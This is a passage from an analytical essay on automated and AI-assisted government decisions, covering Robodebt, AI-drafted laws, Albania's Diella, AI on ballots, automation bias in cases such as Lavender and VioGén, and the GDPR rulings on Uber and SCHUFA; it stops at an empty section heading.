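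A better defence of the line is that discretion includes responsibility for the choice. A court reviewing Anna's penalty can redo the whole decision by checking the date and the amount. When a German court reviews a refusal to waive, it checks whether the authority considered the relevant facts and stayed within its legal limits, but it normally can't substitute its own preference. If software had refused the waiver, no human would have made that choice at any stage. This defence applies even if the software chooses well. It also best explains why section 35a treats discretion and the margin of assessment alike, since courts hold back in both.

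This defence doesn't show that a human must decide first, because an official who reconsidered the whole case on appeal would also take responsibility for the choice. As with parking fines, an authority's general responsibility for its software may be enough when €200 is at stake, but not when the authority decides whether to remove a child from her parents.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that rule-bound automation can also be unlawful. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, because their entitlement depended on that fortnight's income. The scheme compared those reports with annual income figures from the tax office and asked people to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find old payslips, it divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights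 and demanded repayment based on that average.

Suppose Sam earned A$26,000 in a year, all of it in the 13 fortnights when he had a job, and claimed benefits only in the other 13. Averaging his income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although he reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated by averaging wasn't valid. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

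Robodebt would have passed much of the German test. Australian social security law already let computer programs make decisions, and calculating a debt involves no choice between lawful outcomes. But the program applied a different rule from the one in the statute. A ban on automated discretion doesn't prevent this kind of error, and automation makes it worse by repeating it in every case. The agency went from contacting about 20,000 people a year to about 20,000 a week.

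It isn't clear that requiring an official's approval would have prevented the harm. Staff had sometimes used averaging before the scheme began, and senior officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. But officials working case by case had usually asked employers for pay records first, and they couldn't have made the mistake nearly as often.

Robodebt also weakens the case for relying on appeals, as France does. Many people paid because they no longer had their payslips or assumed that the government must be right. Some appealed, and tribunal members had been rejecting averaged debts since 2017. The department kept using the method and didn't challenge those rulings in court, where a judge might have settled the point for everyone.

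In July 2023, a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, and that government websites should explain in plain language when a process is automated. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms and the rules behind them, and proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, and its Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024 and early 2025. A separate privacy law passed in 2024 requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

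Independent examination is the most valuable of these proposals, because an expert comparing the averaging formula with the statute could have found the error before the first letter went out. The disclosure rule would have achieved much less, since people already knew a computer had calculated their debts.

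## Can AI make laws, hold office or vote?

Someone drafts a law, a legislature enacts it and, in a democracy, voters choose the legislators. Hardly any country restricts who or what may write the draft, but almost everywhere only humans may enact laws or vote, usually because the legal wording fits only people.

The Twenty-Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution protects the votes of citizens "eighteen years of age or older", and an age limit makes sense only for beings that grow up. In Albania, anyone eligible for election to parliament may become a minister, and only citizens are eligible. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a March 2026 bill that explicitly mentions AI. It would ask voters to amend the state constitution, but it concerns speech, not office or voting.

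### Laws that software drafts

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, voted unanimously to stop charging residents for a new water meter when the old one is stolen. The councillor behind the ordinance, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that he typed a 49-word request and submitted the result unchanged. He didn't tell his 35 colleagues because he thought they would refuse to vote on it. The council's president first called this a "dangerous precedent" but soon changed his mind.

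Legislators have always voted on text that lobbyists, government lawyers or other legislatures wrote, so the ordinance is as much a human enactment as many other laws. But ChatGPT did more than put Rosário's idea into legal language. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) notes that the text included the chatbot's own suggestions. One reportedly gave the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter and excused the owner from water bills if the city missed the deadline. This decision about public money became law although no councillor had thought of it. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who used ChatGPT to help write a bill on AI, wants such drafts labelled. With a label, colleagues would at least know to look for additions the sponsor never asked for.

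The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI throughout lawmaking. In April 2025 it announced a plan to issue legislation "up to 70%" faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. The UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) describes software that would help propose and draft regulations, simulate their effects, and measure their results after they take effect. Human legislators would still approve and issue the regulations. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* (2026) reports that a January 2026 white paper prioritizes coherence and clarity over speed.

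People may approve laws without much scrutiny if drafts arrive faster than anyone can read them. The UAE government says it has changed 90% of its laws in four years, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*. Human approval also doesn't amount to self-government in the Emirates, because the Federal National Council, the only national body with elected members, is advisory, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members.

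### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella, who he said would make public tenders "100 percent" free of corruption. Diella had been a chatbot on the government's services website since January. It later gained an animated face and the voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who has since sued, saying she never agreed to play a minister. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports on a speech in which the avatar said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

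The president's decrees made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister" rather than appointing Diella. The German broadcaster DW reads Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. On 8 October 2026 it dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, and published its reasons on 9 November. As 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains, the court held that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and set no general rules that it could review in the abstract. The MPs also hadn't identified any power of their own that the decrees took away.

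The court nevertheless described Diella as a platform without legal personality that helps process data on public tenders. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that technology can't create, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and that the official always remains responsible. One judge agreed with the dismissal but thought the court should have stopped once it had found no general rule to review.

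Laws that merely assume officeholders are human are a weak way to reserve office for humans, as a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) shows. The court reasoned that the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to Diella because it isn't a natural person. Rules that would bar a 17-year-old from the cabinet therefore don't stop a government from calling a program a minister. Two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

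The majority is right that Diella never held a minister's powers. Under the majority's principle, an official would be answerable for any tender that follows Diella's advice. But the dissenters have a point about the public, because the government's website called Diella the "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". Diella's role remains in force, according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026).

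The promise to remove corruption has fared badly. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports that in December prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the agency behind Diella placed under house arrest, accusing them of steering contracts to favoured companies. These are only accusations, and they concern the agency's own contracts, not the software's actions. But the people who run such software would be well placed to corrupt its advice.

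### AI on the ballot

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a "qualified elector". "That necessitates being a real person," he told Fortune (2024). Wolfson (2024) reports in *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* that the city clerk disagreed. The county clerk then put Miller's own name on the ballot. Lee (2024) explained in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* that VIC wasn't a registered voter and that people didn't generally know Miller by that name. Miller won 327 votes, about 3%.

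Nobody ruled on Miller's promise. As mayor, he could have signed whatever VIC recommended and still met Wyoming's requirement that a mayor be a qualified elector. In 2026 he applied to run for the US Senate, and the state rejected his application because of the name he wanted on the ballot. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a federal court refused to block the rejection.

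British officials were more relaxed about names, and businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", an avatar that discussed policy with residents and collected their suggestions. Rappler's *No hallucination* (2024) reports that the Electoral Commission said Endacott, not the AI, would be the MP if he won. Euronews' *Meet AI Steve* (2024) reports that he planned to attend Parliament himself and vote according to the feedback his platform received. He came last of eight candidates with 179 votes.

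Following a chatbot isn't obviously worse than following polls or party instructions, as politicians already do. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that an MP owes them his own judgment. On that view, Endacott's plan to follow residents' suggestions would be a failing even without a chatbot. Miller's plan was more troubling, because voters can remove a party leader, but the people who update a commercial chatbot aren't accountable to anyone in Cheyenne.

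### What personhood laws would prevent

Several American states have denied AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post summarising a study of these measures, also counts Tennessee among the four states with such laws, out of twelve where legislators have proposed them.

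Fear of machines in government is one motive for such legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) attributes North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Tennessee's sponsors cited chatbots on ballots in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*.

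Legal personhood doesn't qualify anyone to vote or govern. Corporations have it, but they can't vote except in a few places, such as some Delaware towns that let them vote in local elections. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further than most bills against AI personhood by also barring AI systems from running companies or owning property. The bill, which was still in a House committee in March 2026, doesn't mention public office or elections.

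| Arrangement | Would Ohio's bill prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system stands for election in its own name | Not directly, though election law already prevents it |
| An AI system serves as a company director | Yes, the appointment would be void |
| An AI system spends its own money on political advertising | Yes, because it couldn't own any money |
| A company pays for political advertising that its AI system wrote and targeted | No |
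| A mayor does whatever a chatbot recommends | No |
| A council passes an ordinance that a chatbot drafted | No |

The ban on owning property could matter most for politics. The US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling (2010) lets corporations spend without limit on independent political advertising. An AI system with the same kind of legal personhood could build up money and claim the same right to spend it.

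The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no way to revisit them as the science changes. It also notes that the bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 excluded categories and definitions copied from Utah's law.

### Software that votes for a person

Some proposals would let AI vote on citizens' behalf. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a software delegate. The citizen would give it data, such as questionnaire answers or her reading history, and it would predict how she would vote on each bill. She could let it vote automatically or only advise her. Millions of people could then take part in decisions that a few hundred politicians make now.

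Researchers have tested how well language models predict individual votes. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real American survey respondents and asked how each had voted for president. The predictions matched the reported votes in roughly 85% to 89% of cases, but the descriptions included party allegiance, which strongly predicts how most Americans vote. Predictions for people with no party leaning were much less accurate. A German study by Leah von der Heyde and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 didn't predict votes accurately and that its predictions were biased towards the Greens and the Left.

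Predicting votes on policies is closer to what Hidalgo has in mind. He and two co-authors trained models on Brazilians' choices among policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's remaining choices better than a rule that assumed they agreed with everything their preferred candidate proposed. More detailed data may improve such predictions. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers to a standard social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers.

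AI delegates that vote correctly for most people can still elect the wrong candidate. Suppose 520,000 of a million voters prefer candidate A and 480,000 prefer B. If the delegates wrongly vote for B on behalf of 15% of A's supporters, and for A on behalf of 5% of B's, A gets 466,000 votes and loses, even though nearly 90% of the delegates voted correctly. A would still win if the delegates made mistakes at the same rate for both groups, so a small political bias in the software can matter more than its overall accuracy.

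### Would a perfect prediction be a vote?

According to the argument from democratic authorship, it doesn't matter how accurately AI can predict people's votes, because voting is how citizens take part in governing themselves, rather than evidence of what they want. Similarly, no court would hold someone to a contract because software had correctly predicted that she would sign it. A prediction also relies on a voter's past, and she can break with that past on election day.

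Replacing deliberation has a similar problem, because if AI delegates argued on people's behalf, nobody would be persuaded by a neighbour. Google DeepMind researchers tested an AI mediator that drafted statements a group might agree on, and participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56% of the time (Tessler and colleagues, 2024). But those participants gave their own opinions and judged the drafts themselves.

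A serious counterargument is that AI delegates could represent people who don't vote. More than a third of eligible Americans didn't vote for president in 2024, and far more miss local elections. A nurse who works nights and has no time to study a school bond measure currently has no say in it. A delegate that got her views right nine times in ten would arguably represent her better than not voting does, and better than a legislator who has never met her. She could also argue that she governs herself by choosing, correcting and dismissing the delegate.

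Her reply is convincing if she does those things. It fails if the state gives a delegate to everyone who doesn't opt out, because people who had never thought about a question would then appear to have answered it. The law also varies more than the argument implies. German voters can vote only in person or by post and can't appoint anyone to decide for them, so their vote is a reserved decision in the full sense. British voters can appoint a proxy, who must be a person eligible to vote.

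Both versions could undermine the secret ballot in practice. A delegate that votes accurately has to store a detailed record of its owner's politics, which an employer, an abusive partner or a government could demand to see.

### Influence without a vote

AI can gain influence over lawmaking even if every legislator and voter remains human. A legislator may see only an AI summary of constituents' letters. If 5,000 people write about a hospital closure, the summary may accurately report that most oppose it but leave out the 40 dialysis patients who explain that they can't travel to the next nearest hospital. AI may also have written some of the letters. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The response rates for the two kinds differed by less than two percentage points.

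Chatbots also advise voters directly. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots by giving them the views of invented voters. In 56% of cases, they put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched their positions. The Netherlands already has voting-advice websites that compare a voter's answers with the parties' positions, and anyone can check the comparison.

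Campaigns can use the same technology to change voters' minds. The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative, an advocacy group, told the UK Parliament that persuasive AI conversations, unlike deepfakes, can't be fact-checked and labelled, because they respond to each person's objections as they arise. That is a little too strong, since a voter can check any single claim the AI makes. But rival candidates can't answer a private conversation they don't know about, as they could a poster.

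## When does a recommendation become the decision?

In the housing office described earlier, software can recommend refusing a claim, but a caseworker has to click "approve" before the letter goes out. She is making the decision if she reads the file and might reject the recommendation, but if she approves whatever appears on the screen, the software's recommendation is the decision. The wording of a rule that a human must decide doesn't distinguish between these cases.

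Six things make a software recommendation more likely to become the decision. Reviewers trust machines too readily and have too little time for each case. They get more blame for overriding the software than for agreeing with it, and the screen presents one answer as the default. The software may also determine which cases reviewers see and become their only source of information about those cases.

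### Trust and time

The classic evidence of automation bias comes from a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to about 97% of events. Students with an aid that usually worked responded to only about 59% of the events it failed to flag, although the gauges still showed all the information they needed.

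Officials don't always defer to an algorithm's recommendation. Bail judges depart from risk scores quite often. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. But people may still defer too much to both.

Advice from language models may be harder to resist, because it comes with fluent reasons. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed written cases with ChatGPT's help. Doctors given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored about 73%, while those given only correct advice scored about 85%. The training didn't enable the misled doctors to ignore bad advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better alone.

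Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect governments to use text-generating AI when deciding whether to go to war, though humans will still formally make the choice. They worry that leaders will mistake statistically generated text for careful judgment, and so defer to it even more than to older software.

A reviewer who distrusts the software still needs time to check it. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Israel's Lavender system, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

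At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. The check would also miss most errors, because a man the system wrongly marked as a militant would pass it.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but conflict less about the checking, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army has been able to test either account. The 20-second figure is one person's testimony rather than a measured average.

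Civilian reviewers can face similar pressure, as the Cigna doctors did when they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green says that staff who review Gmail account bans have many cases and a tight schedule.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), humanitarian law researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that rules which slow officers down and make them engage with a system's output may reduce the risk but probably won't remove it.

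### Blame and defaults

Reviewers may approve recommendations they don't believe in. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres scored unemployed people on 24 data points, such as age, disability and time out of work, and put each person in one of three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the shares in the first, second and third profiles as 2%, 65% and 33%. People in the third profile had the most serious difficulties and received the least help.

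The system was officially advisory, and clerks could change the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software recorded each change and clerks were expected to type a justification, though they could accept the profile without explanation.

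Automation bias doesn't explain this well, because many staff didn't trust the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of job centres in an official evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work, but GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the same figure for individual staff.

The override rate also understates how much the clerks influenced results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could do this when matching what a jobseeker said about her main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 preset answers. Choosing a different answer could change the score, and the resulting profile would look like one the clerk had accepted. In some offices the computer did decide, but in others staff treated the profile as one part of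 a broader assessment, so a 1% override rate doesn't mean that the computer decided the other 99% of cases.

Poland scrapped the system after its Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The ruling didn't depend on whether clerks were really making the decisions.

The unequal blame isn't limited to Poland. Chinese judges reportedly had to explain in writing why they rejected a system's recommendation, and American judges seem to get less blame for releasing someone if a tool recommended it. When the machine is wrong, though, the reviewer may still be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This is Green's main complaint about the 41 policies he surveyed. He argues that people generally can't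 provide the oversight these policies ask for, so the policies let agencies and vendors use faulty systems while avoiding responsibility for the harm.

Defaults matter even without any threat of blame. In Spain, police who receive a complaint of domestic violence answer dozens of questions in a system called VioGén, which scores the risk of further violence. The score determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the score but not lower it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers accept the score about 95% of the time.

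The one-way rule sensibly stops an officer from dismissing a high score. But a score that is too low stays too low unless an officer raises it. The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk after she reported her husband in 2022. He killed her seven weeks later. It also cited a judicial review of 98 women killed by partners or former partners, which found that VioGén had rated 55 of them as low or negligible risk.

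Most women in the system have low or negligible scores, and killings are rare, so many killings would fall in those groups even if the scores ranked women well. That figure therefore does not show that the scores rank women badly, or that officers would have spotted more of the danger without them. It does show that accepting a low score can be fatal, which is a reason to ask whether officers considered each score or accepted it automatically.

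A ranking works much like a default. If a screen lists 50 applicants for social housing in order of need, an official with ten flats to allocate will naturally start at the top. She can choose the person ranked 43rd, but she would have to read well past the first ten names to find them.

### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer can't correct a decision on a case that never reaches her. If software scans 100,000 benefit claims and refers 2,000 to officials, the officials may study all 2,000 carefully and still play no part in the other 98,000. This is harmless where the software pays the other claims correctly, but more serious where people who aren't selected get nothing. Polish job centres had little to offer people in the third profile, so clerks rarely considered whether a particular training course would suit one of them. According to the officers, Lavender similarly determined whose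 names the army considered.

Sometimes the reviewer sees the case only through the software. A bank employee may know an applicant's credit score but not how the credit agency calculated it, so she has no basis for disputing it. Language models make the problem worse when the same model summarises a file and recommends an outcome. If the summary leaves out a letter from a tenant's doctor, the recommendation will ignore the letter too. Even an attentive caseworker will find that the recommendation follows from the summary if that is all she reads.

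People and software can also make the same mistake. Greipl gives the example of a military system that identifies threats from the way people walk. A civilian with a disability may move in ways the system's designers didn't consider, and the system may flag her as a threat. An officer who shares the designers' assumption about how civilians move won't see anything to question.

### Do reviewers make decisions better?

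Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better on average than people without it, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content did better. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

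*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, continuously updated follow-up from the same research group, found much the same pattern in 1,955 results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 review. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is much help in predicting how AI would affect decisions in a particular office.

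These losses aren't evidence of rubber-stamping, because a person who approved every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the AI. If people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, some of them must have rejected correct recommendations, and if they do worse than people working alone, some must have accepted wrong ones.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* disputes the pessimistic reading. It reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were tentatively better in studies that told people whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and losses when they didn't.

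That is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it is less reassuring about public decisions, because many officials rarely learn whether they were right. A refused asylum seeker leaves the country, and a jobseeker denied a course disappears from the office's records. Experiments without feedback may be quite realistic for such offices.

### A worked example

Suppose the housing office receives 10,000 recommendations a year, and 5% of them are wrong. The caseworker catches a third of the errors. She also overrides 1 in 1,000 correct recommendations.

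The office then buys a better system that is wrong only 0.5% of the time. The caseworker sees so few errors that she pays less attention and catches only a tenth of them.

| | First system, wrong 5% of the time | Second system, wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 50 |
| Errors the caseworker catches | 167 | 5 |
| Errors that get through | 333 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations she wrongly overrides | about 10 | about 10 |
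| Wrong decisions in total | about 343 | about 55 |
| Wrong decisions without her | 500 | 50 |
| Share of recommendations she accepts | 98.2% | 99.85% |

The caseworker prevents about 157 wrong decisions a year with the first system but adds about five with the second. Tenants are still much better off with the second system, because total errors are more than 80% lower. But with that system, a law that reserves the decision for her has almost no effect on tenants, and the small effect it has is harmful.

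The time she spends on each correction also grows. At five minutes a case, she works about 833 hours a year with either system, but she catches an error every five hours with the first and every 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, with the second. Few people could stay alert when they catch errors so rarely, so the assumed drop in her attention is not arbitrary.

These figures are invented, and a different rate of mistaken overrides would change the result. If she overrode only 1 correct recommendation in 10,000, her review would be slightly useful even with the second system. An office can't know which situation it is in unless it measures both kinds of mistake.

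### Does high agreement prove rubber-stamping?

In the example, the caseworker catches a third of the first system's errors but still accepts more than 98% of its recommendations. Someone looking only at the acceptance rate might conclude that she does nothing. Britain's data protection regulator has advised that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Green objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of automation. Whether reviewers can show that they assessed the output matters more than how often they agree, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of recommendations from a system that is right 95% of the time.

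A high acceptance rate can still be informative if there is a baseline to compare it with. Suppose the software is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, the caseworker working alone is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Working independently, they would agree in 86% of cases, with both right in 85.5% and both wrong in 0.5%. If she accepts 98% of the software's recommendations, it has changed her answer in at least 12% of cases. Many of those changes will be improvements, because the software is right more often than she is. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how much the software influences her decisions rather than whether she is careless.

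The Dane County bail trial hid the score from judges in some cases and found that showing it changed how often they agreed with the recommendation by less than six percentage points. The Polish and Spanish agreement rates have no such comparison, so we can't tell how often a clerk or officer would have reached the same answer alone.

A second kind of evidence is whether people override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an accidental test of this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They evidently used other information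 about the families. This is good evidence against rubber-stamping in that office, though it doesn't show that staff caught most of the errors.

A benefits office could test a caseworker without waiting for a fault by mixing cases with known errors into her queue, much as airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. The share of planted errors she catches would show whether she is really checking, as long as they resemble real ones and she can't recognise them as tests.

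Records of how people work are weaker evidence but much easier to get. If a caseworker approves a 60-page file in eight seconds without opening it, she hasn't considered it, even if the approval was correct. But a file can also stay open without being read. Reviewers' own accounts are the weakest evidence, because most will sincerely say they used their own judgment.

### When the law treats support as a decision

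Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If courts read that word literally, a person could take a decision outside the article with a single click to approve an automated recommendation. Stricter guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law addresses the quality of human oversight well enough.

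Two court cases have tested the limits of "solely". In the first, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 an Amsterdam district court accepted that the decisions weren't solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Uber hadn't established the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had heard the drivers' side in person.

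The ruling is useful because it required Uber to prove that people had really made the decisions. Drivers couldn't have proved the opposite, since they had no way to see what the reviewers did.

The second case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the agency would deny making a decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

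The Uber ruling was based on what the reviewers did, and the SCHUFA ruling on how much the outcome depended on the score. A loan officer who reads every file carefully but nearly always agrees with the score might therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

| Test | A caseworker who clicks without reading | A caseworker who reads every file and agrees 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely automated", read literally | Human decision | Human decision |
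| Regulators' guidance and the Uber ruling | Automated decision | Human decision, if the office can prove that she reads the files |
| SCHUFA | Automated decision | Possibly an automated decision |
| Britain's 2025 act | Automated decision | Probably a human decision |

It isn't settled how far SCHUFA applies when the same organisation produces the score and makes the decision, as the housing office would. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has gone some way towards extending it. In December 2023 it held that a software estimate of jobseekers' chances of finding work could itself be an automated decision if it decisively shaped how the employment service treated them. That reasoning would have fitted the Polish system well, but the system no longer existed by then.

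SCHUFA's test is better at catching human approval that doesn't affect the outcome, since an organisation can't satisfy it by making its reviews look more thorough. But it also catches good systems whose recommendations people follow for good reasons. This matters less under Article 22 because the article allows exceptions, so treating a score as a decision only means that the conditions and safeguards attached to those exceptions apply. If the same test governed a strict reservation, such as a rule that only humans may decide criminal verdicts, a judge could break the law by honestly agreeing with an accurate system.

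None of these tests would cover Lavender, since the GDPR doesn't apply to armies. VioGén falls under a separate EU directive on police data, which restricts solely automated decisions in similar terms.

### Reform in Britain and the EU

The test in Britain's 2025 act is whether a decision had meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The government can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful. They could make the test clearer, but a government that wanted faster automation could use them to accept very light human checks.

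The act has also made it easier for organisations to admit that a decision is automated. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation tells people about them, lets them make their case and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations therefore have less reason to keep a token reviewer, which is more honest. But more people will receive decisions that no human considers unless they ask.

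The EU's Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to several digital laws. The part that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties is already in force. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under regulators' current guidance, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well.

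The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the Uber and SCHUFA rulings would presumably still determine which decisions Article 22 covers. The article would still apply to a bank that drew strongly on a score, but the bank could meet its conditions more easily. A lender could, for example, refuse an online loan automatically without having to show that its staff couldn't have handled the application.

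## Do AI systems judge cases better than judges?

The housing office example assumed that someone knows which decisions are wrong, but in court often nobody does. Suppose a landlord asks a judge to evict a tenant who owes £3,200 in rent. Anyone can check the sum and count the days of notice she received. But the judge may also have to decide whether evicting the tenant is reasonable. If she lost her job in spring and has just found another, two careful judges can disagree without either making a mistake.

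Researchers who compare AI with judges therefore need a substitute for the right answer, and every substitute has a flaw. Reoffending is the clearest, because a released defendant either commits a crime or doesn't, but few kinds of case have a comparable outcome. A reversal on appeal shows only that a higher court disagreed, and many people who lose never appeal. Consistency is easy to measure, but a court can be consistent and still wrong, for example by evicting every tenant. No agreed measure exists for mercy or for whether a ruling develops the law in a good direction.

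### The war-crimes appeal

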